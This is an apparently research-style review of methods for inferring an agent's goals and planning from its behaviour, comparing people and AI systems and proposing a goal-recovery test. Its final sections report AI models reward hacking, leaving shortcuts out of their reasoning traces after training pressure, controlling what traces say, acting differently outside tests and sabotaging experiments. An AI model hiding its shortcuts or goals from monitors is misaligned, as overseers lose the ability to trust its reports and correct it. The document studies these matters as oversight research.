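1. It draws a search budget at random. The budget is the number of states it will examine before it stops.
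2. It searches for a route to its goal. It favours states with a low total of cost so far and estimated distance left, but with some randomness.
3. When the budget runs out, it adopts a partial plan leading to the last state it selected.
4. It follows the plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then starts again.

With the researchers' usual settings, this agent examines an average of 38 states each time it plans.

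The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal, a partial plan for reaching it and a weight. After each action, the hypotheses that predicted it gain weight and the others lose it. The algorithm extends a plan only when the plan runs out, which saves a great deal of computation. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops the weakest. It can also bring back a goal it dropped too early.

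Suppose the observer keeps ten equally weighted plans for each of three gems in a maze, and the agent unlocks a door. If six of the plans for the blue gem, one for the yellow and none for the red include unlocking that door now, the probability that the agent's goal is the blue gem rises from 1/3 to 6/7, or about 0.86.

The method can also infer a goal from a plan that fails. In one of the researchers' mazes, each key opens only one door, and the agent needs to collect two more keys before it heads for the blue gem, but it uses its first key on the nearest door in the gem's direction and gets stuck. An ideal planner that wanted the blue gem would never do this, so an observer who assumed ideal planning would rule out the true goal. The algorithm allows for agents that stop searching for a plan early, and such an agent could easily make this mistake, so the algorithm infers that the goal is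 the blue gem.

The researchers compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning under the Boltzmann rule. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path, and the average computing time per action.

| Task | Candidate goals | Plan search | Boltzmann method | Seconds, plan search | Seconds, Boltzmann method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
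| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

Most of the gap between plan search and the Boltzmann method comes from computation, not from plan search's more realistic model of planning. In the gem and server tasks, the Boltzmann method did no better than chance because it couldn't finish calculating the value of so many states. When the researchers told it in advance which states the agent would visit, it scored 80 per cent on the gems, 96 per cent on the blocks and 100 per cent on the servers, all higher than plan search. Plan search was still more accurate early in the gem task, where it was right 74 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 44 per cent for the Boltzmann method.

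The method has since become much faster. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* reports that it can process 10 to 75 actions per second, and that an extended version matches exact inference over up to 800 goals.

Most of the behaviour in these tests came from simulated agents that planned optimally or exactly as the observer assumed, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried other agents. From the actions of five people, the method identified the right gem 79 per cent of the time and the right word 73 per cent of the time. For artificial agents that followed the Boltzmann rule, it was right 58 per cent of the time for gems and 82 per cent for words. Accuracy was lowest, at 43 per cent, for simulated agents that estimated their distance from the target word more crudely than the observer assumed. It was 87 per cent when the estimates matched. The researchers note that the agents with the cruder estimate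 also behaved more randomly, which makes any inference harder.

### Inferring how long an agent plans

In Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the observer decides in advance how large the search budget usually is. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas showed how to estimate the budget from behaviour. Their method works for any planner that can stop at any moment and still choose an action. Running such a planner for 20 steps also shows what it would have done with any smaller budget, so testing every budget up to 20 takes no longer than testing 20 alone.

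They first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards, which would mean the method inferred the agents' rewards less accurately than their planning depths. However, the agents also chose with some randomness, which no method could have predicted.

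The other two tests used records of human behaviour. In one, a speaker described a colour so that a listener could pick it out from three, and the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other person would understand. The method inferred more reasoning for skilled players and for the hardest sets of colours, but this barely helped it identify the colour the speaker meant. It was right 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for a model that took every description literally.

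For chess, the researchers assumed that people choose moves by a form of Monte Carlo tree search. They inferred longer searches for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and for games with more time. The model predicted 44.2 per cent of moves. An alternative that varied how far players trusted their first impressions, instead of how long they searched, predicted 43.8 per cent. The inferred search lengths make sense, so the method probably does measure something about how much people plan. But it assumed that every player wanted to win, so the test shows that an observer can learn about planning when the goal is known, not that they can infer both together.

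### Attention, mental states and programs

An agent may search well but fail to consider part of its situation. A driver who overlooks ice on a road will plan a route across it, and an observer who assumes the driver saw everything might conclude that he likes driving on ice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer what such a driver overlooks.

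In one model, a driver attends to only some of the objects on the road and plans perfectly as if the others weren't there. Attending to an object carries a small penalty, so the driver usually notices only what matters for the plan. Each driver also has biases towards noticing or ignoring particular kinds of object, and the observer looks for the biases that make the driver's route most probable.

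Standard inverse reinforcement learning did badly on one of these simulated drivers, who tended to ignore ice. Banerjee and colleagues let the method add a reward for driving on ice, change how much the driver discounted the future and make the choices noisier. The best-fitting driver was still too erratic and sometimes missed the destination altogether. It also avoided an ice patch that the original driver often crossed. No reward for ice within the range they allowed could reproduce the effect of not seeing the ice.

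The researchers recovered the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers on a simple grid, and of 215 more in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. On the grid, they estimated the biases about ice and traffic cones accurately but had more trouble with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers attended to parked cars whatever their bias was. The observer knew the drivers' goals throughout, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on people.

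*AutoToM* automates a different choice, which is whether to include an agent's beliefs, goals and observations in the model at all. In one story, a florist sees some fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The method first considers only what she might have seen, and gives even odds on whether she thinks the roses are fresh. It then adds her goal and her action, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses that she knew were damaged. A language model proposes the possible mental states and estimates the probabilities. The method keeps a more complex model if it improves this score:

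score = − uncertainty about the answer − cost × number of mental states in the model

An early version of *AutoToM*, which used GPT-4o to supply the probabilities, answered 80.9 per cent of questions correctly across five question sets about people's mental states. GPT-4o alone answered 63.4 per cent correctly, and a version that used models specified by hand answered 82.7 per cent. The final version of *AutoToM* also outperformed large reasoning models.

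The score rewards confidence even when it is misplaced. In the 1-or-3 example, it would favour the far-sighted model, whose uncertainty after one choice is 0.41, over the correct one-step model, whose uncertainty is 0.69. *AutoToM* doesn't choose between search depths, but a version that did would need to check its models against the agent's later actions. *AutoToM* also takes its candidate models from research on human decisions and its probabilities from a language model's estimates of what people do, so it is likely to interpret an unfamiliar AI system's behaviour as if it were a person's.

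*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ROTE, that does not use goals. A language model writes short computer programs that could have produced an agent's actions, such as "patrol the border until another agent appears, then chase it", and ROTE weights them using Bayes' rule. ROTE predicted the actions of people, scripted agents and household robots controlled by language models, and was up to 50 per cent more accurate than rival methods, including *AutoToM*. Such a program resembles the device descriptions that Orseau and colleagues compared with goals. An observer can use it to predict the agent's next step without learning what the agent would do if that step became impossible.

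| Method | What the observer infers | Who the researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Goal and partial plan | Simulated agents and five people |
| Latent inference budgets | Length of planning, and sometimes the goal | Simulated agents in mazes, people in the colour game and chess |
| *AutoToM* | Beliefs, goals and other mental states | Mostly invented people in question sets |
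| Attention-aware inverse planning | Attention biases, with the goal known | Simulated drivers |
| ROTE | A program that predicts actions | People, scripted agents and language-model agents |

Only ROTE's developers tested their method on agents run by language models, and it predicted those agents' actions, not their goals. The flexible planners in the other studies are still based on ideas about how people fall short of perfect planning.

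### Inferring the planner and the goal together

An observer who is unsure how an agent plans can treat the planner as unknown, along with the goal. Suppose the agent chooses between 1 point now and 3 points later, and the observer starts with four equally likely combinations of planner and goal. The agent actually looks one step ahead and values both rewards. The observer watches it make many such choices, then offers both rewards immediately. The agent takes the 3 points three times in a row.

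| Planner and goal | At first | After many delayed choices | After three immediate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, values both rewards | 0.25 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Far-sighted, values only the small reward | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| One step, values both rewards | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| One step, values only the small reward | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

After the delayed choices, the observer still favours the false goal, but with a probability of only 0.67 instead of near certainty. The observer then identifies both the goal and the planner from the immediate choices. This result does not fully answer the objection, because it depends on the observer having listed only four combinations.

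### A planner that minimises the opposite

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer who puts no limits on what the agent's planner could be can't tell which reward function the agent has, even if they know its whole policy.

For example, the woman at the fork might want to reach the cafe and choose the best street for getting there, or she might want to avoid it and always choose the worst street for doing so.

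| How she chooses | Reward for the cafe | Reward for the library | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the street with the highest reward | +1 | −1 | Left |
| Takes the street with the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | Left |

If the cafe moves to the other street, both versions of the woman turn right. They behave identically at every fork, so an observer can't tell them apart, however long they watch. The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity. A walker who values the cafe at +1 and has a β of 1 turns left with probability 0.88, and so does one who values it at −1 and has a β of −1, because the two minus signs cancel.

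Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function is compatible with any policy. For any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it is given.

Scientists usually reject a strange theory if a simpler one fits the data equally well, but this rule may not rule out a planner that works tirelessly to get what it least wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the strange explanation is about as simple as the ordinary one, because adding two minus signs to a program for one turns it into a program for the other.

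Some useless explanations are even simpler, or nearly the simplest possible. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero for everything. In another, the agent considers only its immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever it actually does. Each needs little more than a description of the agent's behaviour, and any correct explanation must also be able to produce that description. So the observer can't rely on simplicity to favour the true planner and goal.

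These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation happens to be very short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the useless ones. They argue that a realistic account of a person must specify a great many details. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

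People nevertheless agree fairly well about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that we didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think a few simple ones might be enough.

The theorem is less of a problem for an observer of AI systems than for the machines that concerned Armstrong and Mindermann, which infer people's preferences in order to satisfy them. If such a machine gets the sign of a reward wrong, it will act to bring about what the person least wants. But someone who only needs to predict what an AI system will do can use either version of the woman at the fork, because both predict the same turns. Giving the system more time to plan doesn't separate them, since a more careful minimiser of the opposite reward also reaches the cafe more often. The observer can define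 the system's goal as whatever it competently brings about.

That convention doesn't help with ordinary mistakes. For example, on a grid where the useless key is harder to reach, GPT-OSS-20B might move differently if the key were its goal than if the key merely distracted it. The observer needs information about which errors the planner tends to make, and the theorem shows that some of this information must come from a source other than the behaviour being explained.

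### Could an alien mind be impossible to learn?

Armstrong has since suggested that the shared assumptions people rely on might be very hard for an outsider to acquire. He imagines an alien, Alice, who studies humans to learn which of their statements reveal their real preferences. In her own species, statements made in public and with strong emotion are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same is true of humans.

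She finds plenty of support for her theory. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also obey them, so she concludes that the praise is sincere. Each attempt to correct her makes the theory more elaborate. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she discounts the explanation because it was calm and private. If people make the same point in an emotional public speech, it sounds contrived, so she adds a rule that such speeches don't count.

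Alice could look for facts that people have a reason to lie about, and check whether their private or public statements about them are more often true. She would learn when people are honest about facts, but she would need a further assumption to apply this to statements about what they want. Armstrong concludes that the observer may need stronger assumptions than expected, and can keep a wrong one despite a lot of contrary evidence. He doesn't claim to have shown that an alien mind is impossible to learn.

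An observer of a language model has a similar choice between its reasoning trace, its answers to questions about its goals, and its actions. But unlike Alice, the observer can interfere with each one and see what changes, as Chen and colleagues did when they deleted parts of a model's trace.

### A known goal and an unknown picture of the world

An observer who knows an agent's goal and knows that it plans perfectly may still be unable to predict its choice in a new situation. Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind analyse this problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. During training, treatment A worked for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent, and the system learned these effects correctly.

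Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In the training data, 40 per cent of patients had this level naturally. Treatment B worked for all of them and treatment A for half. Nobody observed how the other 60 per cent would respond at that level, so the system must rely on its model of how the body works. The researchers describe two models that fit all the training data equally well.

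| The system's model | Recoveries with A, at the new level | Recoveries with B, at the new level | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can still work out some limits. Among the patients who had the level naturally, B helped more than A did, by a margin equal to 20 per cent of all patients. The remaining 60 per cent could all do better with B or all do better with A. So the system must put B's advantage between −40 and +80 percentage points. This is narrower than the full −100 to +100, but it doesn't rule out either treatment.

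Observing the system in more environments can narrow the range further, and the researchers prove exactly how far when the system understands each environment correctly. They also prove that if the system learns that something about its environment has changed, and the observer has no information about how, the observer can't rule anything out from the system's past behaviour. This might happen when a system notices it has left a test environment, because the observer may not know what the system thinks has changed.

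These calculations assume that the observer can measure the system's goal. But training may have given the system a goal that was only correlated with its reward. The researchers show that the observer then needs an assumption linking the measured reward to the system's goal. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover by the doctors' measure also recover by the system's measure, the range for B's advantage widens to between −64 and +82 points. Without such an assumption, it returns to the full range and the observer can predict nothing about the system's choice.

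### What experiments on AI systems can add

Developers can, at least approximately, put an AI system through the same situation many times, read most of its internal activity and set its goals. Psychologists can't do any of these with a person. Each kind of access removes a different part of the uncertainty.

Repeated runs in designed environments let the observer distinguish explanations that normally predict the same behaviour. Offering both rewards without delay distinguished a myopic agent from one that didn't value the larger reward. An observer could gradually lengthen the detour to the useless key to see how much the agent will give up to reach it. In the medical example, a simulated trial with the second drug would show which treatment the system prefers. But such experiments can only distinguish between explanations the observer has thought of. For example, a strong enough distraction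 would also cause long detours. The system might also behave differently outside the simulation.

A system's internal activity can show whether it took something into account. If an agent takes 1 point now and nothing inside it represents the 3 points available later, its choice is poor evidence that it doesn't value the later points. Researchers have used probes to recover a rough map of what an agent believes about a grid. A probe could also help distinguish a driver who overlooks ice from one who likes it.

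Armstrong argues that even a complete physical description of a brain wouldn't determine its owner's preferences, because preferences are an interpretation of the brain rather than another fact about it. He accepts that knowing what the brain's parts do would reduce the number of assumptions needed. Programmers know which number Stockfish's search is designed to increase. But a researcher who finds a quantity inside a language model that rises before certain actions has to decide whether it represents a goal, a habit or a prediction, usually by studying cases where the answer is already known.

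An observer can train or instruct copies of a system to pursue various known goals, record what they do, and learn the probability of each action under each goal. Otherwise, the planning model has to provide these probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann mention early work that learned a planner partly in this way.

In the 1-or-3 example, suppose the observer knows that the agent values both rewards. Each time the agent takes the 1, the evidence now counts against the far-sighted planner instead of the true goal. After ten choices, the odds typically favour the one-step planner by about 24,000 to 1, the same odds that the far-sighted observer gave the false goal. Knowing the goals also settles the sign of the reward, because a planner that minimised its reward would avoid the cafe when rewarded for going there.

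Using known goals therefore comes closest to supplying the missing assumptions, but it requires two more. The first is that the system adopted the goal it was given. The medical example required this same link between measured reward and actual goal. Researchers can test it in designed environments, for example by separating the intended goal from others that would have earned the same reward in training.

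The observer also assumes that the system plans the same way whether or not the observer knows its goal. The observer can easily check part of this by fitting the planning model on some of the known goals and testing whether it identifies the others. The check is weaker for a goal that a system acquired by accident and pursues only when it expects nobody to notice. Hiding the goal might require more careful planning than any of the tasks used to fit the model, and the observer can't test the model on a goal it doesn't already suspect.

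## How can the gap between human and AI planning be measured?

Researchers can use four methods to check whether a planning model built for people suits an AI system. They can count how often people and the system make the same choice, fit one family of planning models to both, or compare how much effort each spends on the same problems. They can also change the task, or the system's reasoning trace, and see whether the system's choices change as the planning model predicts. A human-based model could do well on any of these measures and still infer the wrong goals, so a direct test has to check the inferred goals.

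### Agreement between choices

The simplest measure, which requires no theory of planning, is how often a person and an AI system choose the same action in the same situation. Researchers judge chess networks such as Maia this way, and the best of these networks match a little over half of human moves.

However, agreement between two players' moves depends on their skill as well as how they plan. Two players who each find the best move in 90 per cent of positions must agree in at least 80 per cent of them, even if one searches millions of positions and the other relies on memory. Easy positions raise agreement further, because almost any way of planning leads to the obvious move.

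Agreement rates can also make the less human player look more human. Suppose a person plays move A in a given position 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. An exact copy of this person would match the person's move only 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), because both choose partly at random. An engine that always plays A would match it 50 per cent of the time. Comparing the probabilities of all three moves avoids this problem, but requires many choices in similar positions.

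A researcher might try to remove the effect of skill by weakening an engine until it plays only as well as a person. In the 2026 master's thesis *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, Rautureau says that limiting computation can do this, but that the resulting play looks synthetic and unnatural. The evidence for this difference in style is anecdotal. If the difference is real, mistakes are more informative than overall agreement, because a person and a system that often make the same poor move may share a shortcut.

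### Fitting one family of planning models

A researcher can instead fit a planning model to some of a system's choices and use it to predict the rest. If the same family of models also describes people, the researcher can compare three sets of predictions, one for each degree of transfer. The first uses the parameters fitted to people, the second uses parameters refitted to the system, and the third uses a different planning model.

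The agent that chooses between 1 point now and 3 points later looks only one step ahead. Suppose that people facing the same choice are far-sighted, with β = 1. The table shows each prediction's average loss in bits, which is the mean of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the agent's actual choice. Lower is better, and giving two options equal probability results in a loss of 1 bit.

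| Planning model | Predicted chance of taking the 1 | Loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, with the human β of 1 | 0.12 | 2.29 bits |
| Far-sighted, with β refitted to 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| One step, with β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 bits |

With the human parameters, the model does much worse than guessing. Refitting the parameters makes it about as good as guessing, and only a different planning model does better than that. No model could get below 0.84 bits, because the agent chooses partly at random.

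A model can also predict choices well while being badly wrong about the agent's goal. If the researcher allows negative values of β, the far-sighted model also reaches 0.84 bits, at β = −0.5, but it then describes an agent that tries to get as few points as possible. More choices of the same kind would never reveal this mistake. Offering both rewards immediately would reveal it, because the model predicts that the agent will take the 3-point reward only 27 per cent of the time, and the agent takes it 88 per cent of the time. The unseen choices should therefore include new kinds of task.

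Fitted parameters are hard to compare between people and AI systems. Chen and colleagues left β out of their four-in-a-row models because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every weight in the heuristic. If a language model's weight for three in a row is twice a person's, that pattern may influence its moves more, or its moves may be more consistent. Chen and colleagues therefore divided each weight by the weight for four in a row and compared the ratios. They also refitted the weights for each language model, so their results are about refitting and replacing models rather than transferring them unchanged.

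Researchers also need to fit models to each person separately. If half of a group always takes the 1 and the other half always waits, their pooled choices look like those of one person choosing at random. Rautureau therefore proposes a statistical test that compares a system with individual players instead of an average player.

### Comparing effort

We might expect two agents that plan in similar ways to find the same problems hard. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study of this by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues. They gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a reasoning trace. The seven types of problem included arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. They timed the people and counted the tokens in the models' traces,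 because a model's running time depends mainly on its hardware.

The models wrote longer reasoning traces for problems that took people longer. Both spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on the grid puzzles. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the study's correlations for DeepSeek-R1. Within problem types, response time and trace length had an average correlation of 0.57, so one explains roughly a third of the variation in the other. The correlation between each type's average response time and average trace length was 0.97, but it is based on only seven points.

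Part of such a correlation may come from question length rather than reasoning, since a longer question takes longer to read and may also give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on choosing between explanations, and found that question length correlated at 0.67 with response time. A clear link remained for GPT-OSS-120B after controlling for length. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) used accuracy instead of time, and found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on everyday reasoning problems that people more often got wrong.

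The correlation is therefore probably real, but researchers disagree about what it means. The critic Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, whose performance might correlate even though their mechanisms differ. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in behaviour and did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) explains that systems that differ internally can still distribute effort similarly if each adapts to the demands of the task.

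Comparing effort alone can miss differences in how planners search. In *LexiCon* (2025), reasoning models wrote more tokens when the best plan was longer, as a careful planner might. But the researchers read DeepSeek-R1's traces and found that it did not keep several lines of search open at once, which they consider necessary for finding the best plan.

A second group of critics, Vankov and colleagues, raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning-effort setting and found little change in accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for sums as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that trace length might be a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang tested two models at three effort settings and found that the correlation between trace length and human response times hardly changed. They inferred that models learn during training how much to write on each problem. But the setting had little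 effect on trace length, and almost none in arithmetic, so one would expect little change in the correlation.

Their arithmetic results are better evidence that trace length doesn't just reflect wordiness. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder version of a sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Carrying a digit clearly slowed people down when the sum was in numerals but not when it was in words. GPT-OSS-120B's trace lengths showed a similar pattern.

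Traces can look careful without reflecting difficulty in this way. Hu and Wang report earlier work on models that learned to imitate the traces of other reasoning models. The imitators still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied.

A correlation across problems also doesn't show when an agent gives up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed data from the 2025 study and compared attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' traces were about a quarter longer on failed attempts than on successful ones.

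Wang explains this with a rule for when further thought is worthwhile:

value of another step = expected improvement in the result − cost of the step

An agent following this rule stops when the value falls below zero. People may abandon a puzzle quickly when they see no way forward, whereas a model may keep predicting progress, or training may have biased it towards long answers. The data can't distinguish these explanations. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle. When Wang analysed people and models separately in a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer in both groups.

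The difference matters when inferring goals because persistence is often evidence of what a person wants. Someone who works on a puzzle for an hour probably cares more about solving it than someone who gives up after a minute. An observer who applied the same reasoning to a language model could mistake a long, unsuccessful attempt for strong motivation.

### Changing the task or the trace

Two planning models that fit the same past choices can predict different responses to a change. In the 1-or-3 example, a researcher could raise the later reward from 3 points to 5. The far-sighted model, with β = 1, predicts that an agent who values both rewards will then take the 1 point 2 per cent of the time, down from 12 per cent. The one-step model predicts that the agent will still take it 73 per cent of the time. The researcher can run the same experiment on people and on an AI system.

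Researchers can also change a language model's trace. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the models' analysis, and Wang proposes varying the trace's length. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, assign each run a random token limit, and measure how often the model succeeds at each limit. If success rises with the limit, the long failures may be a side effect of a sensible policy. If success levels off while the traces keep growing, the extra text contributes little.

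*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) applies a similar test to biased judgements. If a longer reasoning trace works like careful human thought, it should reduce bias. The results instead agreed with earlier studies that cast doubt on whether the trace is the model's real reasoning. The researchers counted the tokens each model used because the limit they requested only indirectly controlled how much it thought.

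An experiment of this kind can mislead if the change affects more than the researcher intended. For example, an agent that overlooked the later reward may notice it only because the number is now larger, and its response would then look like foresight. An edited trace may also confuse a model because the text no longer makes sense. Researchers can check for this by deleting a similar passage that shouldn't affect the choice, such as the analysis of a rejected move.

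Nobody can edit a person's thoughts the way they can edit an AI system's reasoning trace, so experiments on traces don't directly compare AI systems with people. Giving people time limits is only a rough equivalent.

### Why none of these measures is enough

All four measures can be applied while the agent pursues a single known goal, but to infer a goal, an observer needs to know how the agent's behaviour would change under a different one. Suppose people make a certain chess move 60 per cent of the time when they are trying to win and 10 per cent when they are trying to lose. An AI system makes it 60 per cent of the time in both cases, because it loses by making subtle mistakes later. When both are trying to win, people and the system make the move equally often. But the move favours "trying to win" by 6 to 1 if a person makes it, and is no evidence of either goal if the system does.

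An observer can infer an AI's goal correctly even when the AI plans very differently from a human, as when a spectator infers Stockfish's goal from its wins. Measures of planning can help explain why an observer misread a goal, but checking whether the observer misread it requires comparing the inferred goal with the true one.

### A goal-recovery test

A goal-recovery test would make that comparison for people and AI systems together:

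1. The researchers choose tasks in which different goals call for different actions, and list the possible goals.
2. They assign these goals at random to people and to an AI system. Both groups do the same tasks with the same information.
3. One observer model reads the actions of both groups without being told the goals. It uses the same planning model, parameters and prior throughout.
4. The researchers compare how much probability the observer gives to the true goals in each group.

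Suppose the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.8 when watching people and 0.4 when watching the AI system. The probability has halved, so the loss is log₂(0.8 / 0.4) = 1 bit. Over many trials, researchers would average the logarithms. If the observer infers a full reward function instead of choosing from a list of goals, they could use a STARC distance.

Counting correct answers could miss this loss. If there are four possible goals and the observer gives the AI system's true goal 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each, it still ranks the true goal first. The researchers also need to check calibration, which is whether goals given a probability of 0.9 are correct 90 per cent of the time. Suppose there are two goals and the observer always gives its favourite 0.9. If it is right 90 per cent of the time about people and 60 per cent of the time about the AI system, it is well calibrated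 for people but overconfident about the AI system.

| Group and observer | Correct | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| People, confidence 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| AI system, confidence 0.9 | 60% | 1.42 bits |
| AI system, confidence lowered to 0.6 | 60% | 0.97 bits |

The observer identifies the AI system's goal correctly more often than not, but its loss of 1.42 bits is higher than the 1 bit it would lose by always giving even odds. Lowering its confidence removes nearly half of the gap between the two groups. The rest remains because the observer picks the wrong goal more often for the AI system.

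The remaining gap may come from a bad planning model, or the AI system's actions may reveal less about its goals. To separate these causes, researchers need a second observer, fitted to the AI system's behaviour on other tasks with known goals. In the one-bit example, suppose this observer gives the system's true goal a probability of 0.7. Then log₂(0.7 / 0.4), or 0.81 bits, comes from using a human-based model. The other 0.19 bits remain even with the fitted observer. The model transfers after refitting if refitting the human model's parameters is enough to reach 0.7, and after replacement if reaching 0.7 requires a different planning model.

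The people and AI systems being compared should also be equally skilled, since it is hard to infer the goal of an agent that fails at everything. Weakening a strong system might change how it plans, so it would be better to recruit people of varying ability and compare the system with those who succeed about as often as it does. Success rates should match for each goal separately, because a system might be as good as people at winning but much worse at losing on purpose.

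Researchers should report results separately for goals they assign and goals a system acquired in training, because success with one does not guarantee success with the other. Assigned goals are easier to test because the goal is stated in the instructions, but a system might pursue them more openly than its other goals. To test acquired goals, researchers could train copies of a system on different rewards, check that each copy had adopted the intended goal, and then test the copies without mentioning any goal. The nearest human equivalent is people's long-standing preferences, which researchers would also have to measure separately.

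No published study appears to have carried out this test. Murthy and colleagues came close by fitting nearly the same politeness model to people and language models with similar instructions, but they compared the fitted weights, not how accurately one observer could identify both groups' goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues inferred the goals of people and simulated planners, but not of language models. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) used 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for objects. It compared how well different observers inferred the searcher's goal, whereas a goal-recovery test would compare how well one observer infers the goals of different agents.

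Four-in-a-row would be a practical game to start with. People and language models have already played it, and researchers could ask players to win, to lose or to fill a particular part of the board. If the loss typically varied by about 1 bit between trials, researchers could measure the gap to within about 0.2 bits with 200 independent trials in each group.

### Reasoning traces as an instrument

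A language model might write its goal in its reasoning trace, so an observer that reads traces could infer the goal much more accurately than one that sees only actions. People provide no such record, so including traces for the AI alone would make the comparison unfair. Researchers could run the test on actions alone, then add the traces and measure how many bits of information about the goal they provide.

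A trace can leave out what influenced the answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites experiments in which researchers gave reasoning models hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned it less than half the time. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, so the real computation probably doesn't take place in words.

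Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning reward without doing the task properly. The model left 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4 per cent by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

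Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as these signs, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An observer relying on the traces would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

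This run was small and not part of any released model. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change. An observer that had learned to read a model's traces before such training would therefore need retesting afterwards.

Some models can also control what they write in their traces. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. If a model scores high, leaving a goal out of its trace is weaker evidence that it lacks the goal, though the score doesn't show that the model hides its goals.

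Researchers at Anthropic use traces more cautiously in their work on models that sabotage experiments. They want to distinguish a model that fails to notice a harm from one that notices and acts anyway. They form a possible explanation by reading the trace alongside what the model appeared to believe and which alternatives it had. They then test that explanation by checking how the model's behaviour changes in similar runs or when they remove part of the setup.
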